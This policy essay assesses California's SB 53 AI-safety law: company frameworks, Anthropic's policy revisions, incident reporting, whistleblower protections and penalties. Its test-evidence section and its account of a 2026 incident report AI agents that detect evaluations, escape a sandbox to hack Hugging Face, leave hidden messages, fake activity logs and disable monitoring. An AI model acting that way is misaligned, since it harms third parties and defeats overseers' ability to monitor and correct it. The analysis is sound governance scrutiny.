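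The study graded companies' written commitments, not what the companies do, so a score of 34% doesn't measure how safe a company is. A developer may do more or less than it writes. The benchmark is also partly SaferAI's own, since Siméon Campos is an author of both the study and the risk management scheme behind its criteria. Another group might weight the 65 items differently. The companies wrote these documents before SB 53 took effect, so newer ones, which must cover the law's ten topics, may be more complete.

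In the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues are more cautious and call the effectiveness of these frameworks uncertain. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also considered it too early to say how SB 53 would affect companies' practices or the risks themselves. "Uncertain" is a fair description of evidence that consists mainly of documents, but this uncertainty does not support the view that the frameworks are useless.

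### What a passed test proves

When large developers release a model, much of what they publish is test results. They test the model by questioning it on dangerous subjects, setting it tasks, and asking experts to attack its safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests can't support the most important safety claims, however well developers run them.

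They argue that behavioural tests can't verify some claims about what a model lacks, such as the claim that it has no hidden objective or isn't disposed to deceive its developer. These tests record what a model does, and a model that hides its objective during tests leaves the same record as a model without one.

This argument is correct about proof, but regulators rarely need proof, and a test can be good evidence without it. Suppose that before testing, an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A harmless model always passes the test, and a model with a hidden objective fails it half the time. One pass lowers the official's estimate to about 5%, and five independent passes lower it to below half a percent. But if a model with a hidden objective can recognise every test and behave well during it, five passes leave the estimate at 10%. The strength of the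 argument therefore depends on how well models can recognise tests.

The evidence has moved in the critics' favour. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that models exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers also acknowledge the difficulty. In its log of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a danger threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

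The argument is weaker for other risks. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and can support narrower claims, such as bounds on demographic bias. If a model gives expert help with a pathogen in a test, readers have good reason to worry, whatever its hidden objectives. Published tests can therefore show danger more reliably than safety, which is still useful in a law meant to give early warning.

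Seth and Sankarapu's treatment of SB 53 is less convincing. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary policies, they compared how much access to a model would be needed to check the safety claims with how much independent evaluators can usually get. They gave SB 53 their worst rating, red, which means that a check would need access that evaluators don't currently have at scale. But SB 53 asks a developer to describe its risk assessments, not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu say they are judging what an outsider could verify, not what would satisfy the law, and they concede that the ratings depend partly on judgement. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of the vetoed SB 1047, although SB 53 has penalties of its own.

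Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model as a remedy. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that detects signs of a particular state in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the experimenters had access to the model's internals, which current laws don't give outside verifiers. The methods are also immature, and a company might train a model to satisfy the probe without making it any safer. Seth and Sankarapu ask for voluntary trials, and say that if these fail, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. For now, a clean test record is evidence of limited and uncertain strength, especially for claims that a model isn't deceptive.

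### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Even a clear, checkable promise is useful only while the company keeps it in force. In the best-known example of a company withdrawing one, Anthropic ended an unconditional commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

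Anthropic made a serious argument that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

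Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic also promises to match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise clearly covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when many people would most want a company to stop.

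In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the public more. It introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security and other safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments" but also says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. The policy moved in the same direction as California's legislation had between SB 1047 and SB 53, towards weaker limits on conduct and more disclosure.

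The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and argued that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. The defence has some merit, because a company that expects to break a promise under pressure misleads the public by keeping it on paper, and readers can better predict what the company will do from a weaker promise that is sincere. But the public still lost a commitment that critics could have quoted back at the company when it came under pressure.

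SB 53 did not prevent this. Anthropic does not treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework under the law. In December 2025, Anthropic said it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose, and the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves statutory duties to such documents. Yet when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the existing practices that the law would formalise. The best-known promise therefore stayed voluntary, while the compliance framework acquired legal force. The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk still covers what the company says in either document.

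The result would probably have been the same if the policy had been the framework that SB 53 requires. The law would have required Anthropic to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both on the day the new version took effect. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu 2025) quotes the company as saying that under the law such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is a fair summary of the statute, which lets companies abandon commitments if they publish the change and a justification.

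A company can also loosen a rule after breaking it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which may well be true. Under SB 53 a company could do the same. It would remain liable for the original breach, but the looser rule would apply from then on.

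Not every revision weakens the policy. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in under five months, so anyone relying on it has to keep checking for changes.

### Changes that the companies did not point out

Readers without time to compare every version of a framework will depend on the company's summary of what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how far such summaries can be trusted. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and tracked 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of those developers. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose,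 or what would follow from a result. Zhu then assessed whether someone who read only the company's summary would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of the changes. These pairs contained 392 material changes, and the companies did not identify 252 of them (64%) in their accounts. In about half of those cases, the company mentioned the general type of commitment but not the particular change or its direction. In the rest, 30% of all the material changes, it gave no hint. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold partly by AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. In the new version it referred only to "historical rates", and in the announcement it said that it had sharpened its definitions.

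Companies were also less likely to identify changes that weakened a commitment. Their summaries left out 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to conceal anything, since the people who write the summaries may care most about the new measures they have worked on. Either way, readers get too favourable an impression.

Anthropic's rewrite shows that a company can announce a revision openly without identifying most of the changes. Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3.0, and the company's account failed to identify 58 of them. The account explained at length why Anthropic had loosened its unilateral commitments, but didn't mention that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for most of its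 revisions, but it didn't publish one for this revision, which was the largest.

Zhu also reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 commitments that the companies added. Including them, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Additions aren't always improvements, but the lower figure represents the revisions as a whole more fairly.

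The method has limits. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did the first round of classification, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second person checked the work independently. When two other Claude models reclassified a sample of fifty items, they agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material but much less on whether the company had announced it. Most of those disagreements were about whether a change had been fully or partially announced, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Both figures also fell when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, from 64% to 49% and from 30% to 20%.

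SB 53 requires a company to justify a material modification to its framework, but the company can explain its reasons without saying which commitments changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction, which a redline would largely do. This would take little work, because the company already has both texts. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to this proposal by calling for a changelog that states how and why a framework changed, though a general description could satisfy that as well.

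Zhu found no sign that SB 53 had made companies more forthcoming. Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three pairs completed before January 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Zhu recognises that this is a poor test of the law because there are so few pairs. Another weakness is that one of the five later pairs is Anthropic's rewrite of a policy that the company doesn't treat as its legal framework.

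Anthropic's compliance framework is better evidence, because the law does apply to it. By July 2026 the framework was in its fourth version, and the company provided an itemised list of changes. But it had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website that hosted them, so readers couldn't check the list against the originals.

### Whether the law asks for the right information

The studies so far examine what companies wrote, but Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (January 2026) examines the statute. It compares SB 53 with ten principles from a framework for overseeing AI throughout its life. On a four-level scale, SB 53 scored no higher than 2 ("partial") on any principle.

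| Rating | Principles |
|---|---|
| 2, partial | Security, transparency, cooperation |
| 1, vague | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centred design, reliability |
| 0, absent | Data stewardship, explainability |

SB 53 got a low mark for safety because it doesn't ban the release of any model or require continuous monitoring. It lost marks for accountability because it doesn't require an independent audit. It got only partial credit even for transparency, because nothing in it ensures that readers understand what companies disclose. The analysis concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", whereas the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

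This is a useful checklist of what the law leaves out, but it covers only the statute's text and can't show how much the omissions matter. A law written for one purpose will score badly against ten principles, which the table counts equally even though some are much more relevant to catastrophic risk than others. The zero for data stewardship, for instance, partly reflects the absence of rules on intellectual property, which have little to do with biological weapons.

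*California's Disclosure Gambit*, the companion essay from Stanford Law School, uses a different scale and only four principles, so its scores shouldn't be combined with the other set. SB 53 gets 2 out of 5 each for governance, safety and accountability, and 1 for data stewardship, an average of 1.75. The essay also argues that disclosure changes conduct only when enforcement and performance standards back it up. It notes that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements haven't stopped ecological decline, and nutrition labels haven't ended obesity.

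These examples show that disclosure can't solve a large problem alone, which few supporters of SB 53 would deny. They leave open whether disclosure helped, because nobody can observe how the financial system or the national diet would have turned out without it. Nutrition labels are also a doubtful comparison, since they are meant to influence millions of hurried shoppers, while a safety framework can matter even if only a few dozen specialists and officials read it.

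*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that disclosure rules for AI training data can fail. Legislators may require information that doesn't serve their stated goal, officials may be unable to check what companies disclose, or accurate disclosures may change nobody's behaviour. The paper isn't about SB 53, but these failures could occur under any disclosure law. SB 53 is clearly exposed to the first, because a company's description of its approach may reveal little about the risk itself. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's authors, was also the first-named author of the California Report, so doubts about disclosure aren't confined to opponents of the policy.

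### The value of a weak document

Supporters can accept most of this and still defend publication, because people need to see a weak promise to criticise it, compare it with others or legislate against it. The studies in this section support that argument. Because twelve companies had published their frameworks, Stelling and colleagues could show that the industry could reach a score of 54%. Companies also find it harder to call a commitment impractical once a competitor has made it.

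Criticism sometimes changes the text, too. After readers pointed out unclear language in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic issued version 3.1, which defined its threshold for automated AI research more precisely. The company said the edits didn't significantly change the policy's substance. None of these studies reports a company restoring a safeguard because outsiders had objected to its removal, which would be stronger evidence of criticism's effect.

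Public comparison also tends to reward companies that explain too little. Zhu could not calculate a rate of unannounced change for xAI because the company had not published an account of any of its four revisions. xAI is therefore excluded from the headline figure, while Anthropic, which publishes more about its changes than any other company in the study, supplies many of the most quotable examples. Grades also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% in December 2025 for a version that the company replaced two months later.

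These documents are more useful to legislators than to critics, because legislators can require what companies decline to promise. California could quickly adopt Zhu's proposed changes as an amendment, and independent auditors could check some of the claims that outsiders can't. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. That would be a larger change, and SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to do it.

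## Do incident reports and whistleblowers bring dangers to light?

Companies choose most of what goes into their published frameworks and transparency reports, so the government often has to learn of bad news in other ways. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to OES, and it protects employees from retaliation for taking certain concerns to the authorities.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OES concluded that the attack fell outside SB 53, although many people would expect an AI safety law to make a company report it.

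### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with their usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped it and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

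| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has breached its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 4 August | Last day to report to OES, if a report was due and the 15 days ran from 20 July |
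| 10 August | An OES official tells legislators that the attack was not reportable |
| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their findings |

The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from the company's own technical report, published in August. There is some dispute about what OpenAI knew before 20 July. In a lawsuit over the attack, California's Attorney General alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so any deadline would have fallen earlier if OpenAI knew enough earlier.

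### Was a report due?

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident. The shorter reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois would therefore have made no difference, even if those states' laws had been in force.

**Stolen or altered weights.** Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Financial loss isn't enough. A thief might wait months before using a stolen model, and the developer would owe OES no report under this category during that time, when a warning would be most useful. The category did not cover the Hugging Face attack, whatever the agents had access to, because nobody was physically hurt.

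**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena read this category as requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A lawyer might argue that smaller harm is enough if it comes from a risk of that size, but the Hugging Face attack did only limited financial damage. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law doesn't cover the risk of a cyberattack that a model carries out at a person's direction, however large. Officials would also be unlikely to need a company's report to learn of a disaster large enough to qualify.

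**Loss of control.** This category also requires death or bodily injury, and the statute doesn't define loss of control. Experts disagreed about whether the phrase suited the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objected to the phrase because the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. Without a death or injury, no report was due under this category in any case.

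The **deception** category doesn't require harm, so it is the only one under which OpenAI might have owed a report. But it covers an incident only if the model deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and does so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover a model that deceives a customer or an outside evaluator, or one that breaks out openly.

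The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably fell outside the exception, since the evaluation was not designed to produce an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made the exception sound broader than it is, describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

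The exception still leaves a gap, because a developer that sets out to provoke deception and gets an alarming result has no incident to report. One argument for the exception is that a reporting duty might discourage companies from running the hardest tests. But those tests may also produce some of the best early evidence of danger.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in August, when the research nonprofit METR, one of the outside investigators, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Developers use such logs to monitor their models, so faking them looks very much like the conduct the deception limb describes.

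The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the statute addresses. They are probably right that a cautious official would not require a report. But the condition concerns risk, so the small amount of actual harm doesn't settle whether the incident meets it. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as two routes to catastrophe, and these agents did both. The statute also gives no baseline for deciding whether a risk has "increased".

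OES took the narrower view. At the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold". An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local, which also quoted Snow, didn't report how he had applied each condition, and he testified sixteen days before METR published its findings. If the faked logs made the incident reportable, the 15 days to report it would have ended on 10 September at the latest, and earlier if OpenAI already knew about them.

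No published account documents a report from OpenAI to OES about the attack. OpenAI may still have sent one, since the reports are confidential and a company can volunteer information it isn't required to report. KQED notes that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, which it did not name.

A later discovery may fit the deception criterion better. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If these agents were doing ordinary work rather than being tested, the exception for evaluations would not apply. Whether a report was due would still depend on how deceptive the behaviour was and how much risk it revealed.

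The developer first judges whether an event qualifies for reporting. If it decides that the event doesn't, OES may never receive the information it would need to disagree. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires companies to establish deception and increased risk before they report, even though officials often need a report to find out whether either was present.

### Who brought it to light

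Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public. KQED reports that it spotted and stopped the intrusion without outside help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an AI agent, but its first announcement did not identify the developer. OpenAI identified itself five days later, although OES reads SB 53 as not requiring the company to tell the state anything. Nothing in the published accounts shows that the threat of scrutiny encouraged OpenAI to be candid, though supporters of the law could argue that it did. OpenAI also had other reasons to speak up, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

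This way of finding out about incidents works only if the victim notices and is willing to talk. Hugging Face is a technology company with people who could recognise and stop an attack, and many other targets would not be. The other incidents that emerged in 2026 came out in various ways:

- Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.
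- Meta disclosed a similar breakout in the days after OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.
- In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local notes that nobody had disclosed it before.
- In November, the Attorney General's complaint stated that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

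None of these accounts credits a report to OES with bringing a danger to light. In July, KQED wrote that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. The figure of 80 is a partial answer for one company, and the public learned it from a lawsuit.

OpenAI also set limits on its voluntary openness. It let METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigate the attack, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the incident and responded. Their report was therefore much more informative about the agents than about the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said it was still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the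 company knew it".

### A wider trigger

The attack changed what some of the main participants wanted from the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. The company's definition, as quoted by Engadget, covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which would include the Hugging Face attack. But the quoted request is for monitoring, and a company could monitor its models without telling anyone what it found, so the amendment would also need a duty to report.

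Arnold and Llerena would broaden the trigger for reports to cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. The theft of a model or the loss of control over one would count even if it did no harm. They argue that because the reports required today are so short, a broad trigger would add little work for companies, and that legislators could keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let companies deal with the immediate problem before reporting most incidents, perhaps with a brief notice first.

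OES is right that a trigger can be too broad, since an office that hears about every odd result may miss the serious ones. But 80 losses of control at one company is a manageable number, and a state trying to learn how often agents escape would want to know about most of them.

Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. In September, he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. His two statements are compatible, but the second is a significant concession about SB 53's definition.

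### What OES can do with a report

Reports go to OES through a portal on its cybersecurity centre's website. The California Legislature required the form to include only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

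A one-paragraph report on the Hugging Face attack could have met these requirements. Arnold and Llerena write that, to judge how worrying the attack was, officials would have needed to know how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions and incentives the models had, and how the models differed from the publicly available versions. They would also have needed to know how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, whether there had been earlier warnings, and what would change before testing resumed. SB 53 gives OES no express power to demand answers or to write rules requiring fuller reports. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

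Another concern is whether OES has the expertise to assess these reports. It is a disaster agency, and the work requires an understanding of how models are tested and monitored. The institute argues that both OES and the Attorney General need access to specialists and should work closely together. OES has since hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report. The published criticism doesn't establish how many others at OES can do this work, so it is better evidence of what the office needs than of how well it is performing.

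In that Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. They expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more consequential, and want the government to get fuller information about them. Better sorting would help OES use the reports it gets, but it wouldn't help with events that companies don't have to report.

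Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. CalMatters (2025) noted soon after the law passed that its transparency measures do not give the public full visibility. The legislature reasoned that incident reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a sensible reason to keep some details confidential, at least for a time. Arnold and Llerena reply that outside experts helped greatly in working out what the Hugging Face attack meant, and could do so only because the companies had published the basic facts.

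The statute is more restrictive about sharing the summaries that large developers send OES on catastrophic risk from internal use. The provision that lets officials send incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government doesn't mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because information about unreleased models may matter most to national security, where the federal government usually leads.

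OES's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will probably reveal little about individual events. OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It may also choose to say less because so few companies build frontier models that even basic details could identify one. The statute doesn't expressly require OES to publish the report, but it also doesn't list the report among the records exempt from public requests.

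The report could still show how many qualifying incidents OES reviewed and perhaps what kind they were. A low number could mean that little had gone wrong, that companies had failed to report, or that most of what went wrong didn't meet the definition. If OES applies the view it took in August, the report would not have to count the Hugging Face attack.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can in principle fill some of these gaps, because they may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. But late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people it protects. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) found that these amendments were made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes.

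Earlier drafts of California's law protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final version protects only a narrower category of "covered employees". Winshell points out that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The Institute for Law & AI says contractors also do some of the most relevant work, including safety evaluations and attempts to break a model's safeguards. California's expert working group had recommended protecting contractors.

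The amendments also narrowed what people can report. When no law has been broken, a covered employee who reports a danger is protected only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a problem was big enough to qualify.

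SB 53 protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the danger they report exists, even if they can't prove it or turn out to be wrong. Winshell's article therefore goes too far in claiming that the law protects workers only after harm has occurred, apart from those who accurately predict a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI also explains that every employee, covered or not, is protected when reporting a suspected violation of SB 53. An engineer with no safety duties could, for example, tell the Attorney General that the company had broken its own framework or lied about it.

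The institute still shares much of the concern. It worries that the catastrophic threshold will deter people from speaking up, since nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk with much confidence, and a danger to 49 people would apparently not meet the threshold. It also isn't clear who counts as a covered employee. The term might include anyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and an employee deciding whether to report a danger may not know which reading a court will choose.

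The penalties for retaliation are small for these companies. The institute puts the state's fine at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. It expects private lawsuits to be a stronger deterrent, because an employee could win damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, however, argues that unclear remedies will make such cases long and expensive.

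Encode, one of the law's three sponsors, defended the narrower version. Its vice president for political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. He said that Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' fears about trade secrets and whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. This is a weaker argument for narrowing SB 53's protections than for limiting what people can disclose to journalists, because SB 53 covers disclosures to the authorities or within the company, and the state can keep those reports confidential.

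The Public Press couldn't establish who asked for the late amendments. Wiener said he couldn't remember the details, and his office declined to name the people involved, though Gandhi said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers might do them. Wiener called the law a bold new step because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. Winshell replies that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already do this, and cover contractors as well.

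The narrow definition of an incident also weakens protection for employees. Suppose someone at OpenAI had learned of the Hugging Face attack before the company announced it, and feared that it would stay secret. If the attack wasn't reportable, OpenAI's silence would not by itself have violated the reporting duty. The employee could still have claimed protection by showing a reasonable belief that a report was due or that the attack had broken some other law. A covered employee could also have argued that the attack revealed a catastrophic danger. Those arguments are respectable, but relying on them would be a lot to ask of someone whose job is at stake.

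The published accounts of the 2026 incidents don't credit any protected disclosure under SB 53. An employee may have made one in confidence, and the Attorney General's first anonymised summary of such reports, also due from January 2027, should give some indication. In September, an Anthropic researcher took a more public route, resigning and speaking openly about the dangers of AI. This drew attention to the issue but gave the state no specific incident to investigate.

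## Can the state enforce the duties?

Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue a developer for the penalties in SB 53, though journalists and campaigners can accuse it of breaking the law and OES can receive its reports. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' hacking, the first page of his complaint cited two laws older than SB 53.

### What the Attorney General can do

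The penalty clause allows only monetary penalties, up to $1 million per violation, so an Attorney General who wants a court to order a company to change its conduct will probably have to rely on another law.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that whistleblowers can themselves sue over violations of their rights and recover their legal fees. Only one official can bring any other case, so a violation will go unenforced if he thinks the case is too technical or too expensive.

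In February 2026 Bonta said that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He was then investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had generated of people without their consent. Investigators could see those images, but to prove that a developer broke its framework, they would often have to find out what happened inside the company, and perhaps what an unreleased model could do.

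### Weak promises and unchecked promises

Annika Schoene, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, argues that the state can't enforce anything if the framework a company discloses is inadequate. If the company promises little and keeps its promises, the Attorney General can't sue it for breaking its framework, however dangerous its models are. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave an example in its November 2025 memo. If a company identified a substantial catastrophic risk from a model that people are already using, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk, though the company's own framework might.

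Schoene is right about the duty to follow a framework, but the ban on false statements applies whatever the framework contains. A company with a weak plan that assures the public its models are under control could still be liable for misleading people about catastrophic risk, but one that openly admits to doing very little would not be liable under either rule.

ARI's other main criticism is that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this description, since it gives no official the job of regularly comparing a developer's promises with its internal records.

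The events of 2026 fit ARI's prediction fairly well. A watchdog group made the first public allegation of a breach, using information that OpenAI had published. Bonta's lawsuit arose from a cyberattack that the victim had announced. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that on the day he filed it, his office was still encouraging anyone with relevant information to get in touch.

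SB 53 helps once the state suspects a breach. Investigators know that a framework exists and that the company must keep the unredacted version for five years, and they can subpoena it. But they need a reason to start looking, and they may never have one if a breach leaves no trace outside the company.

In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They also list several early design choices for the state, including how detailed frameworks should be. Of these, the level of detail may matter most for enforcement, because it is much easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one.

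### What a $1 million penalty is worth

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. OpenAI's finance chief said that the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At $20 billion a year, $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue, or about 26 minutes' worth.

The EU's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The table also includes the $10 million maximum penalty from an earlier draft of SB 53 and California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the two older laws that Bonta used against OpenAI.

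| Maximum penalty | Amount at $20 billion a year | Share of revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, per violation by each defendant | $2,500 | 0.0000125% | 4 seconds |
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Earlier draft of SB 53, per violation | $10 million | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

These figures are rough because an annualised rate projects a recent period over a whole year. A fast-growing company's actual revenue for the year is lower, so the penalty is a slightly larger share of it. But no reasonable correction would close the 600-fold gap between California and the EU.

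Whether a penalty deters a company depends on what the company would gain from the breach and how likely the state is to prove it. If OpenAI had to delay a launch by a week to follow its framework, and lost 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $3.8 million, assuming annual revenue of $20 billion. If it thought the state had a one in four chance of proving a breach, the expected penalty would be at most $250,000. The 1% and the one in four are invented, but the penalty would still be too small to deter a breach under a wide range of other assumptions.

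The calculation leaves out much of what a company would worry about, including repeated violations. The penalty clause refers to severity but doesn't specify whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or thirty. Eighty violations at the maximum penalty would cost $80 million, only about a day and a half of revenue. It would take 600 to reach the EU's maximum.

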